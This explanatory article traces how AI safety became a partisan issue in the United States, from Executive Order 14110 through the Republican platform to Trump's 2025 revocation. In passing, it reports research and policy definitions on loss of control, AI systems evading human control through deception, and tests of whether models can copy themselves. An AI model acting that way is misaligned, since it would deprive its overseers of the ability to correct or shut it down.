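# AI safety and party politics in the United States after Executive Order 14110

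## What it means for AI safety to belong to one party

AI safety refers to work and policy meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. In American politics, the term mostly refers to preventing harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. President Joe Biden, a Democrat, made the subject a federal concern with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, and President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. AI safety was beginning to look like a Democratic cause, though it had not clearly belonged to either party at first.

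The evidence only partly supports describing AI safety as one party's issue. Seven months after the Paris speech, Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill that would require AI developers to submit their largest models to federal testing. Whether the description fits depends on which harms count as safety and on whether it is applied to national leaders, legislators or voters.

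### Which harms count

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in England, defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. Read literally, that includes harm from a navigation app that sends a driver the wrong way. The political argument has mostly been about what legislators call catastrophic risk, the risk that an AI system causes or enables mass death or very large damage.

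How much harm counts as a disaster is a matter of choice. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on frontier models, sets the threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft, analyzed by a California State Assembly committee, set the number of people at 100. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, legislators had in mind disasters in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a crime or a cyberattack without meaningful human involvement, or evades the control of its developer or user.

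That last possibility is called loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They argue that for this to happen, a system would need the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people would have to deploy it somewhere with enough access to do damage. On their reading of the evidence in February 2026, models showed early signs of these capabilities, mostly in laboratory tests, but at levels too low to enable loss of control. Some of the experts they cite think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think catastrophic outcomes of this kind are implausible.

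Legislators have sometimes defined loss of control more broadly. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut, counts as a "loss-of-control scenario" any case in which an AI system deviates from its operators' rules or works beyond the scope they intended. A customer-service chatbot that promised a refund against company policy would seem to qualify. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models defines loss of control more narrowly, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model (reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025).

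Governments also choose which parts of safety to work on. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing body known until June 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, concentrates on risks such as weapons and cybersecurity, while South Korea's institute includes loss of control in its mandate. The paper cautions that regulators who overestimate the danger of losing control may neglect harms that are more immediate and easier to measure.

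The more immediate harms of AI, such as bias, invasions of privacy and lost jobs, raise different questions from catastrophic risk, which concerns rare events on a very large scale. A hiring program that screens out applicants of one race harms people one at a time, on an ordinary task, and it can do so while working exactly as its makers intended. Scientists have moved the boundary between the two kinds of risk. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy and copyright in their 2025 edition but left them out in 2026, when they kept effects on employment as a separate "systemic" risk.

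Politicians have often combined the two sets of concerns. Biden's order included both reporting requirements for frontier models and provisions on civil rights and workers. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines an "adverse AI incident" to include loss of control and weaponization by a foreign adversary, as well as a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. "AI safety" may therefore mean rules on discrimination to a politician who attacks it and job protection to a voter who endorses it.

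### How an issue acquires a party

Few people have settled opinions about frontier models, but most people who follow politics have a party. A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that tells supporters which side of an issue is theirs. Suppose a voter has never considered whether AI companies should report their safety tests to the government. She hears a president she trusts call the requirement a burden on American innovation, and she opposes it without having studied it. A supporter of the other party can hear the same speech and decide to favor the requirement. When this happens often enough, the result is partisan coding, in which people come to see the cause as belonging to one party and judge it on that basis.

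Voters can divide by party over AI even if party leaders say nothing about it. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes Americans as already sorting themselves this way, by applying their party's positions on labor unions, corporate regulation and free markets to AI. By contrast, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, observe that AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. They ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why. Both accounts can be true, since party membership may predict what people think about an issue that few of them care much about. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which draws on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that the outcome depends on whom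 the public believes AI will enrich or harm. Both surveys deal mainly with AI's economic effects, so neither is much of a guide to opinion on catastrophic risk.

AI safety can become associated with one party among national leaders, legislators or voters, and the evidence differs for each group. Leaders produce orders, speeches and platforms, but a handful of people write these, and they show what leaders want supporters to think rather than what supporters believe. Legislators leave a record of votes and co-sponsorships, in which individuals can break with their leaders, as Hawley did when he wrote a bill with a Democrat. The evidence on voters comes mostly from surveys, and answers about an unfamiliar subject can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Each party may also be divided internally. A writer in City Journal, arguing for faster adoption of AI, complains that part of the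 right sees the technology as a source of growth while another part has become one of its most determined opponents, out of concern about children's safety, social disorder and the power of large technology companies.

The documents also differ in legal force. An executive order directs federal agencies within powers the president already has, and the next president can revoke it. A party platform states intentions and binds nobody. A federal statute normally needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and the president's signature. It can bind companies directly, and it lasts until Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down or it expires. If Congress had passed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, for instance, developers who refused to take part in testing would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day, and the testing program would have ended after seven years unless Congress renewed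 it.

### State legislators before the parties had taken sides

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, *Policy & Internet*, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how legislators treated AI before strong national cues existed. In December 2021 the three political scientists emailed 7,355 state legislators. About 2 percent responded, representing 129 offices in 44 states, and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. The researchers also traced four cases of AI regulation through hearings, testimony and votes between 2019 and 2022, one in Idaho, one in Illinois and two in Colorado.

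In the survey, 65 percent of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed more about who should regulate AI and how. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred softer oversight. Republican support for building up the government's own AI expertise was 31 percentage points lower than Democratic support.

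The findings of agreement call for some caution because the sample included only roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. A gap between the parties on a yes-or-no question would have to reach about 17 points to be statistically significant, so moderate disagreements could easily have gone unnoticed.

Jacobson and colleagues derive four possible triggers of polarization from the survey and the cases. One is disagreement over what the problem is. In 2019 Idaho legislators considered a bill on pretrial risk assessment, the use of algorithms to help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that these tools could be racially biased, and the draft would have required proof that they were not. Opponents answered that the bias did not exist or was only theoretical. The bill's Republican sponsor then argued instead that nobody could see how much weight the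 tools gave to each factor. Legislators dropped the bias requirement, kept public access to the workings of the tools, and passed the bill unanimously in a Republican-dominated chamber.

The choice of policy tool can also divide the parties. In 2019, Illinois passed a law with bipartisan support that required employers to notify job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews. An amendment two years later required employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state if they relied solely on AI to decide whom to interview in person. The amendment contained no enforcement provisions, and one Republican defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

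Whether an AI bill divides the parties also depends on which stakeholders take part. When Colorado debated AI in insurance pricing in 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups spoke in favor of it, and no academics testified. It was a familiar fight between business and advocacy groups, and the vote followed party lines.

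The remaining trigger is the policy field, or "subsystem", in which legislators place an issue, such as criminal justice, education or labor. Each field has its own lobbies, experts and party positions. Choosing a field is different from choosing which committee or agency handles a bill. In 2022 Colorado legislators considered limits on facial recognition in a bill that covered schools as well as the police. A bill on policing alone would have evoked familiar party positions. Including schools seems to have weakened them, since some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill a year earlier voted for this one. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic subsystem shopping, in which advocates look for the field where their proposal will meet the least resistance.

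But the witnesses at the facial recognition hearings also differed. Six academics supported the bill, and only two people testified against it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. With four cases and four triggers that overlap in this way, the study can show how each trigger might work but not how much each one mattered.

Its explanation for the early agreement has little to do with AI as a technology. Neither party owned the issue yet, so a bill's supporters could describe the problem in whichever way gave the least offense. Legislators from both parties were willing to hear academics on specific questions. Some established businesses wanted regulation because AI threatened them. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that lose business when courts release defendants without bail, was central to drafting the Idaho bill. AI developers had not yet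 organized much lobbying in the states. Some of the agreement was also shallow, because a Democrat could vote for a notification rule as a first step toward stronger regulation while a Republican voted for it hoping to prevent stronger regulation.

It is hard to know how much of this applies to Washington. The survey took place almost two years before Biden's order and asked about policing, autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and jobs, but not about catastrophic risk or loss of control. The legislators in the four cases had no presidential order or national platform from which to infer their party's position on AI policy. The researchers studied only bills that became law, so they could not observe partisan fights that killed a bill. Their claim that the room for cooperation has shrunk since 2022 rests partly on other people's polling and on federal events such as Vance's speech.

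Still, the cases suggest a prediction about federal politics. Legislators from both parties could agree on risks that looked new and technical, but they split when a bill tied the same technology to race or to the size of government. If frontier models follow that pattern, a requirement to test them should attract more Republican votes on its own than in a package with rules on discrimination. Advocates would then have good reason to try reframing, which means giving the same or a similar policy a different justification to win a different audience. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as the most prominent in American AI policy, but none of these is politically neutral. In the 2021 survey, 65 percent of Democrats and only 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI-controlled weapons outweighed the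 benefits, so an advocate who presents AI safety as a national defense issue is using a frame in which the parties already disagree about what the danger is.

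## The bipartisan start and the Biden order, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Six months later, a Senate subcommittee questioned the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how the government should regulate AI. Democrats controlled the Senate, so Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, which deals with privacy, technology and the law. Hawley was its ranking member, the senior Republican. They held three hearings on AI between May and September 2023. Senators from both parties showed interest in new rules, though they did not always worry about the same harms.

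### The Senate hearings and the licensing framework

Altman wanted rules too, and told the senators on 16 May that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical", as CNN (2023) reported. Dick Durbin, Democrat of Illinois, and Lindsey Graham, Republican of South Carolina, discussed the merits of a national AI regulator, and Altman supported the idea, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023).

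Hawley raised the possibility of disaster, asking whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or more like the atom bomb, Courthouse News reported. Blumenthal listed harms closer to ordinary politics, including discrimination, the harassment of women, voice cloning and, as the worst nightmare, the loss of huge numbers of jobs. Hawley had everyday concerns too, and his office put election integrity and company liability in the headline of *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023).

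Catastrophic risk took up much more of the second hearing, on 25 July. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, and two prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In his written testimony, Russell described a decade of research on how people can permanently keep power over machines more powerful than themselves (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, was originally meant to note a handful of remarks about existential risk (threats to human survival), but there were so many that it became a partial transcript. According to Senator Hawley's office, he also asked about Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, the security of the AI supply chain and the offshoring of AI-related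 jobs (*Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

The law firm Crowell told its clients in *The Future is Here* (2023) that the July hearing had highlighted "bipartisan unanimity" on regulating AI. The few senators in the room did agree that some kind of regulation was needed.

In September, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote a one-page plan based on the hearings. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces it as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The plan would require companies to register with a new independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would have to test its models before deployment, manage their risks, govern its data and report adverse incidents.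 The oversight body could audit applicants.

The rest of the plan went beyond frontier models. It would let people harmed by AI sue the companies responsible, and Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, would not protect AI products. Export controls would keep advanced models and hardware from China and Russia. Companies would have to label deepfakes, tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and follow strict limits on generative AI involving children.

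Licensing would have given the government more control over developers than Biden's order did less than two months later. The senators also wanted companies held liable for violating civil rights. A conservative Republican was therefore willing to sponsor a plan that combined testing of frontier models with civil rights protections, at least when the plan also let people sue technology companies and kept American hardware from China.

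It is unclear how many other Republicans would have followed him. The framework had two sponsors and was not yet a bill. At the third hearing, on 12 September, Blumenthal addressed colleagues who thought existing laws were enough, so he evidently expected resistance. He promised that "there will be regulation" and hoped to have legislation by the end of the year (his office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*), but Congress passed no such law.

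Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader, led a separate effort with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They organized the AI Insight Forums, closed meetings where senators heard from executives, researchers and advocates. The first took place the day after the third subcommittee hearing, as Miller (2023) noted in *Transcript*. The forums gave Republicans and Democrats the same briefings but did not settle what a law should contain. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported that the group's 2024 policy framework left most of the work of writing a bill to the committees.

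### What the companies promised in July

While the Senate held hearings, the White House negotiated directly with AI companies. On 21 July 2023 Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House fact sheet, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces, groups them under safety, security and trust.

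The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological attacks or cyberattacks. They also agreed to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its outputs, since anyone who steals the weights has in effect stolen the model. They promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, publish reports on what their systems could and could not do, and give priority to research on bias, discrimination and privacy.

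The developers made these promises to a Democratic White House, without Congress's involvement. The promises show that the leading developers accepted safety testing in principle, but not that Democrats and Republicans agreed on it. The White House was already presenting AI as both a safety and a civil rights issue. According to the fact sheet, Vice President Kamala Harris had met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders earlier that month to discuss AI. Biden also promised an executive order, which he could issue without Congress, and bipartisan legislation.

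### What Executive Order 14110 required of developers

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. The measures on catastrophic risk were mostly in section 4 and depended on the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered large general-purpose models that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses.

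Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to have the Commerce Department require reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the order based the requirement on computing power, which companies could calculate in advance. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biden did not explain the lower threshold, but biological models can presumably be dangerous at a much smaller size.

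Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where they were and how much computing power they had. This applied to machines in one data center, connected by a very fast network, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the general threshold for models in about eleven and a half days and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. In practice it would take longer, because clusters do not run at their theoretical maximum.

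Developers had to give the government information about:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws in a system, often by acting as an adversary would, and any measures the company had taken in response.

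The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could help someone obtain biological weapons, find and exploit flaws in software, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

Section 4.2 required companies to report to the department on the most capable models, but it gave the department no power to license a model or block its release. A company could have reported an alarming test result, released the model the next day and still have met the requirement. Blumenthal and Hawley, by contrast, had proposed giving a regulator power over such models.

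NIST had 270 days to produce its guidance, including advice on managing the risks of generative AI, secure software practices for developers, and methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. The Energy Department was to build tools to test whether models produced nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The White House science office was to design a framework for how companies that sell synthetic DNA should screen orders for dangerous sequences. Agencies that fund life-sciences research would then require the scientists they funded to buy from suppliers that followed the framework.

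Two days after Biden signed the order, Harris announced in London that the Commerce Department would set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST. She timed the announcement to coincide with the opening of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute was to develop tests and guidance for advanced models, work similar to what Biden had just assigned to NIST. The administration created the institute, like the reporting duty, without new legislation from Congress.

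### Civil rights and workers in the same order

In the order's opening paragraph, Biden listed discrimination, job losses and threats to national security together as risks of AI. He then set out eight principles for federal policy. The first was that AI must be safe and secure. Another was support for workers, who needed "a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining". He also committed the government to using AI policy to advance equity and civil rights, building on his earlier order on racial equity.

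Later sections of the Federal Register text assigned agencies tasks based on these principles. The Labor Department had to write principles for employers on job losses, pay and surveillance of staff, after consulting labor unions and others. It also had to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when using AI in hiring. The attorney general had to report on AI in sentencing, parole, bail and predictive policing. Housing officials had to issue guidance on tenant screening, and the health department had to plan how to build "equity principles" into medical AI. A section on energy and science also referred to "an equitable clean energy economy".

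Most of these provisions had less legal force than the reporting duty. They called for guidance, plans and reports, and several only "encouraged" independent regulators to consider using powers they already had. Some, such as the sections on fraud, patient safety and robocalls, had no obvious link to either party, but the passages on racial equity and collective bargaining did, and these appeared within the first few pages.

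The two halves could have been separated. A developer could report its biological weapons tests to the Commerce Department whether or not housing officials wrote anything about tenant screening. But the definition of red-teaming, which was central to the safety measures, included "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of the flaws testers might look for. The temporary list of tests to report did not mention discrimination, but NIST's guidance could have added it. Republicans who suspected that safety testing would turn into policing what chatbots said about race could cite that definition.

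There was a reasonable case for covering everything in one order, because the same agencies would have to handle many of the problems, and discrimination by hiring software was already a practical concern while a model that could escape human control was not. The political drawback is clearer from the state cases that Jacobson and colleagues studied, where disagreement over race was one of the triggers that divided legislators. But civil rights had not deterred Hawley in September, so combining the subjects cannot have been enough by itself to lose every Republican.

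Biden's reliance on executive power gave opponents a separate objection. Someone could favor testing frontier models and still doubt that a president should use a 1950 defense production law to demand the results. Republicans had no vote on the order and no chance to bargain over its contents. Biden had little reason to expect Congress to act quickly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 181 AI bills proposed in Congress in 2023, up from 88 the year before, and notes that none had produced a comprehensive law. Acting alone was faster, but it left the policy open to the repeal that Republicans promised nine months later.

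### What local officials thought before the order

Two surveys by Hatz and colleagues partly test whether the order created the disagreement between the parties. Both took place before the order, when officials' views should have been similar if the order was the cause. The surveys covered elected officials in counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents, and the organization CivicPulse drew a random sample for each. In the spring of 2022, 524 officials completed the first survey, and in May and June 2023, 504 completed the second. ChatGPT came out between the two. Republicans made up 57 percent of the combined sample and Democrats 36 percent.

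The main question was whether officials agreed that the government should regulate AI.

| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Gap between the parties | 32 points | 16 points |

The gap was already about 30 points in 2022, well before Biden signed the order. Jacobson and colleagues also found a gap of about 30 points among state legislators in 2021, though their survey used different questions.

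The parties were closer on what AI would do. Hatz and colleagues found no significant difference between them on most questions about its effects, from surveillance to the risk of war. Where the parties did differ, Republicans were slightly more pessimistic. They were less likely than Democrats to expect AI to improve physical health or the quality of life. Since Republicans were also less favorable to most of the specific policies in the survey, their lower support for regulation seems to have come from their views about government rather than from greater faith in the technology. The parties differed most on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and also differed widely on higher corporate taxes. They did not differ significantly on stricter data privacy rules.

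The survey is less informative about AI safety. Seventy-two percent of all officials supported regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair", with Republicans less favorable than Democrats. Because the question combined safety with fairness, as Biden's order later did, the answers don't show which word Republicans disliked. The survey's fifteen policies did not include licensing or reporting requirements for frontier models.

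The evidence that the gap narrowed by 2023 is also limited. Republican support rose by 25 points and Democratic support by 9, but Democratic support had less room to grow because it started much higher. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Hatz and colleagues also surveyed different people each time, so they could not observe whether individuals changed their minds. The evidence for an increase in overall support is stronger. More than half of the officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, which suggests that party leaders could still influence many of these opinions.

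The parties' disagreement over how much the government should regulate AI began at least two years before the order and resembles their disagreement about regulation in general. It is harder to tell whether the order stopped the parties from moving closer together, because Hatz and colleagues did not repeat the survey after October 2023. The Republican shift might have faded anyway once officials had to choose between actual policies. But before the order, a Republican who favored regulation could imagine a version that suited him, perhaps one like Hawley's. Afterward, the most prominent version was a Democratic president's, which covered collective bargaining and racial equity as well as the tests for biological weapons.

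## The Republican platform and the repeal, November 2023 to January 2025

On 2 December 2023, 33 days after Biden signed the order, Donald Trump promised to cancel it while campaigning for the Republican nomination in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids* (Barton, 2023) called his speech "meandering". Trump gave censorship as his reason, telling the crowd that Biden's homeland security secretary had just admitted "weaponizing" AI against Americans for their political speech, according to The Post Millennial's *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden's executive order*. He also promised to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" on his first day in office, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*.

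That was an odd complaint to make about Biden's order, which called for standards for labeling AI-generated content but did not tell anyone to moderate what people post online. Trump's supporters were getting a party cue about AI and free speech before most of them had any reason to know what a frontier model was. In the remarks the two outlets quoted, Trump did not discuss whether developers should test their models for dangerous abilities.

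### Objections to the Defense Production Act

In Washington, Republicans first objected to the law Biden had used to make developers report to the government. Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington State, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told administration officials on 13 December that the requirement was so broad that it "moves us into a permission based approval process", Axios (2023) reported. Saif Khan of the Commerce Department replied that the government was only gathering information. Rounds, who was working with Schumer on AI legislation, said he did not doubt Biden's intentions, but "we'd like to do this with legislation".

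The opposition was better organized by late January 2024, when Politico published *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (Chatterjee and Bordelon, 2024). Staff for Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, were exploring changes to the Defense Production Act that would weaken the order. John Thune, the Senate Republican whip, was working with Cruz. Americans for Prosperity, a group founded by the conservative Koch brothers, had sued the Commerce Department, but only for records about the Act and AI.

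In February, 20 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the commerce secretary (Route Fifty, *States clash over what responsible AI looks like*, 2024). They said they "share the goal of safe, trustworthy AI", according to the Utah attorney general's office, but argued that the Act allowed a president to order the production of defense materials, not to supervise a new technology. They also repeated Trump's warning about speech, writing in a passage quoted by Fox News that the government might use its control over AI for "censoring responses in the name of combatting 'disinformation'".

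Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, set out the legal case at the House Oversight Committee's March 2024 hearing, *White House Overreach on AI*. He argued that Congress wrote the Act to deal with threats to American industry's ability to supply what national defense needs. The United States already led the world in AI, he said, and the White House seemed more worried about too much AI capability than too little. He added that making companies report their test results would not increase production, and that the president could not use the Act to get ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills at the time.

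Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, answered that there was, "no kidding", a national security concern, as Chatterjee and Bordelon reported. Presidents had often used the Act outside wartime, and Trump had invoked it to speed up the response to Covid-19. But speeding up the supply of medical goods is much closer to the Act's original purpose than collecting safety test results. No court ruled on this use of the Act before Trump revoked the order.

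Nancy Mace of South Carolina, the Republican who chaired the March hearing, also argued against the order on national security grounds. She said that making developers hand over information about their best models would leave the government holding a "target list" for foreign spies, and that hackers had broken into the commerce secretary's email account the year before. The catastrophe she worried about was losing America's lead to China. But she praised Biden's provisions for hiring AI experts into government. Gerry Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat present, read out praise for the order from witnesses whom Republicans had invited to an earlier hearing, including one who had called it "a big first step".

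### The investors who backed Trump

Some venture capitalists had a financial interest in the order. In December 2023 Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a manifesto against regulating "math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are floating-point operations, the calculations the order used to define its reporting threshold. Horowitz wrote that his firm's political donations would go to candidates who shared its views on technology.

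The following June, Trump boasted on a podcast that the "tech guys" in California had given him $12 million, TIME reported. In July, Horowitz and his partner, Marc Andreessen, recorded a podcast explaining why they supported him. Andreessen said he feared that the United States would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China moved ahead, according to an Associated Press article in Fortune. Horowitz read aloud the Republican platform's promise to repeal the order and said it sounded like a good plan. He said he and Andreessen had discussed AI proposals with Trump over dinner.

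The investors who endorsed Trump probably did not give him the idea of repeal, since he had promised it in Iowa months earlier. They may have influenced the reasons he gave. In Iowa he talked about censorship, while the July platform put innovation first. But Mace and other Republicans had been making the innovation argument since at least March, without any obvious prompting from investors.

JD Vance, a former venture capitalist whom Trump chose as his running mate that month, raised a different concern, telling a Senate hearing that fear of AI was being used to justify rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents". Large developers can afford compliance staff that start-ups cannot, so a politician could oppose AI regulation out of distrust of big technology companies.

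### What the platform promised

A party committee approved the platform on 8 July 2024 and convention delegates adopted it on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. TIME wrongly gave the date as 8 June. The committee vote was 84 to 14, and one member complained that the leadership had allowed no amendments or discussion (Straight Arrow News' *Republican platform goes heavy on immigration, avoids abortion ban*). Marjorie Hershey, a political scientist, called the document "a series of outtakes from Trump's rally speeches" in The Christian Science Monitor's *New GOP platform reflects Trump’s dramatic reshaping of the party*.

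AI was a minor subject in the Republican platform (Republican Party, 2024). It opened with twenty promises in capital letters, none about AI, and its AI policy appeared in a chapter on the economy, between paragraphs on cryptocurrency and space. Republicans promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which they said "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. They said they would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

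The charge about innovation is hard to support with the order's 2024 requirements, since developers could release their models whatever the tests found. The critics had a better argument about what might come next. McMorris Rodgers expected that developers who had to report to the government would eventually need its permission. Chilson pointed out that Biden had defined AI broadly enough to include insurance models and ordinary business software, so the guidance he had ordered from dozens of agencies could eventually affect companies that had never trained a frontier model.

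Those concerns are reasonable, but they are predictions, and Republicans offered little evidence that the order had already done harm. The party gave reporters no further explanation for wanting the order repealed, according to Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order*. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI company Scale and a supporter of the new administration, called the order too long but declined to say which part was harmful, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*. The public also knows little about how the confidential reporting worked in practice.

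The charge about left-wing ideas had more basis in the order's text, which included racial equity and collective bargaining. Democrats presented those concerns as part of safety. At the November 2023 London summit on catastrophic risk, Harris asked whether a faulty algorithm that cost an older man his health coverage was not "existential" for him. MeriTalk reported that Cruz also criticized the guidance that followed the order, complaining that NIST's new framework for generative AI counted misinformation, environmental impacts and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases" among the technology's risks. The claim about censorship was much weaker, because the order itself did not restrict speech.

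Neither charge rebuts the case for guarding against catastrophic risk. Someone could accept both and still want the government to know whether a new model makes it easier to build a biological weapon. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order at the White House, told TIME it would be alarming if Trump's campaign considered its national security safeguards "radical liberal ideas". It seems more likely that the paragraph was written without much thought about those safeguards.

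Republican voters seem to have supported some parts of the order more than others. In an Ipsos poll from the fall of 2023, cited by Defense One, more than 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported developing standards and tests to make AI systems safe. Only 39 percent of Republicans wanted to make it easier for highly skilled immigrants to enter the country, another of Biden's aims. Republicans were also less keen on measures about AI in criminal justice and health care.

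### Senator Cruz and the AI Safety Institute

On 31 July, about two weeks after the convention, the Senate Commerce Committee voted on the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Its sponsors included Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Democrat who chaired the committee, and several Republicans, among them Young. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill that week, according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy.

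Cruz said the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute" run by political officials and big technology companies. The bill had Republican sponsors, and the institute would write voluntary standards. Because Cruz was objecting to legislation before Congress, his complaint was no longer mainly about presidential power. He won an amendment, nicknamed "no woke AI", to stop federal agencies from requiring AI policies to promote critical race theory, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024). Transformer said the amendment also covered rules that AI systems be "designed in an equitable way". Critics told IT Brew (2024) that Cruz was trying to undo protections in Biden's order.

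The committee rejected another of his amendments, which he had defended by saying that environmental assessments for every innovation would "surrender to China". His proposal to require agencies to get congressional approval before signing international agreements on AI also failed. Communications Daily (2024) reported that Young was the only Republican to vote against it. The committee then passed the bill by voice vote.

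Jacobson and colleagues' state cases suggested that safety testing would win more Republican votes without rules on discrimination attached. The committee came close to trying this with an amended bill that combined a safety institute with limits on what agencies could require about equity. The committee passed the bill by voice vote with no recorded dispute, which fits the prediction, but there is no record of who supported it. The full Senate never passed the bill.

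### What the January 2025 orders did in law

Trump revoked Biden's order with *Executive Order 14148* (2025), within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. Biden's order appears there in a long list, between one on Covid-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In his introduction to the list, Trump criticized diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", and did not discuss AI. He rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

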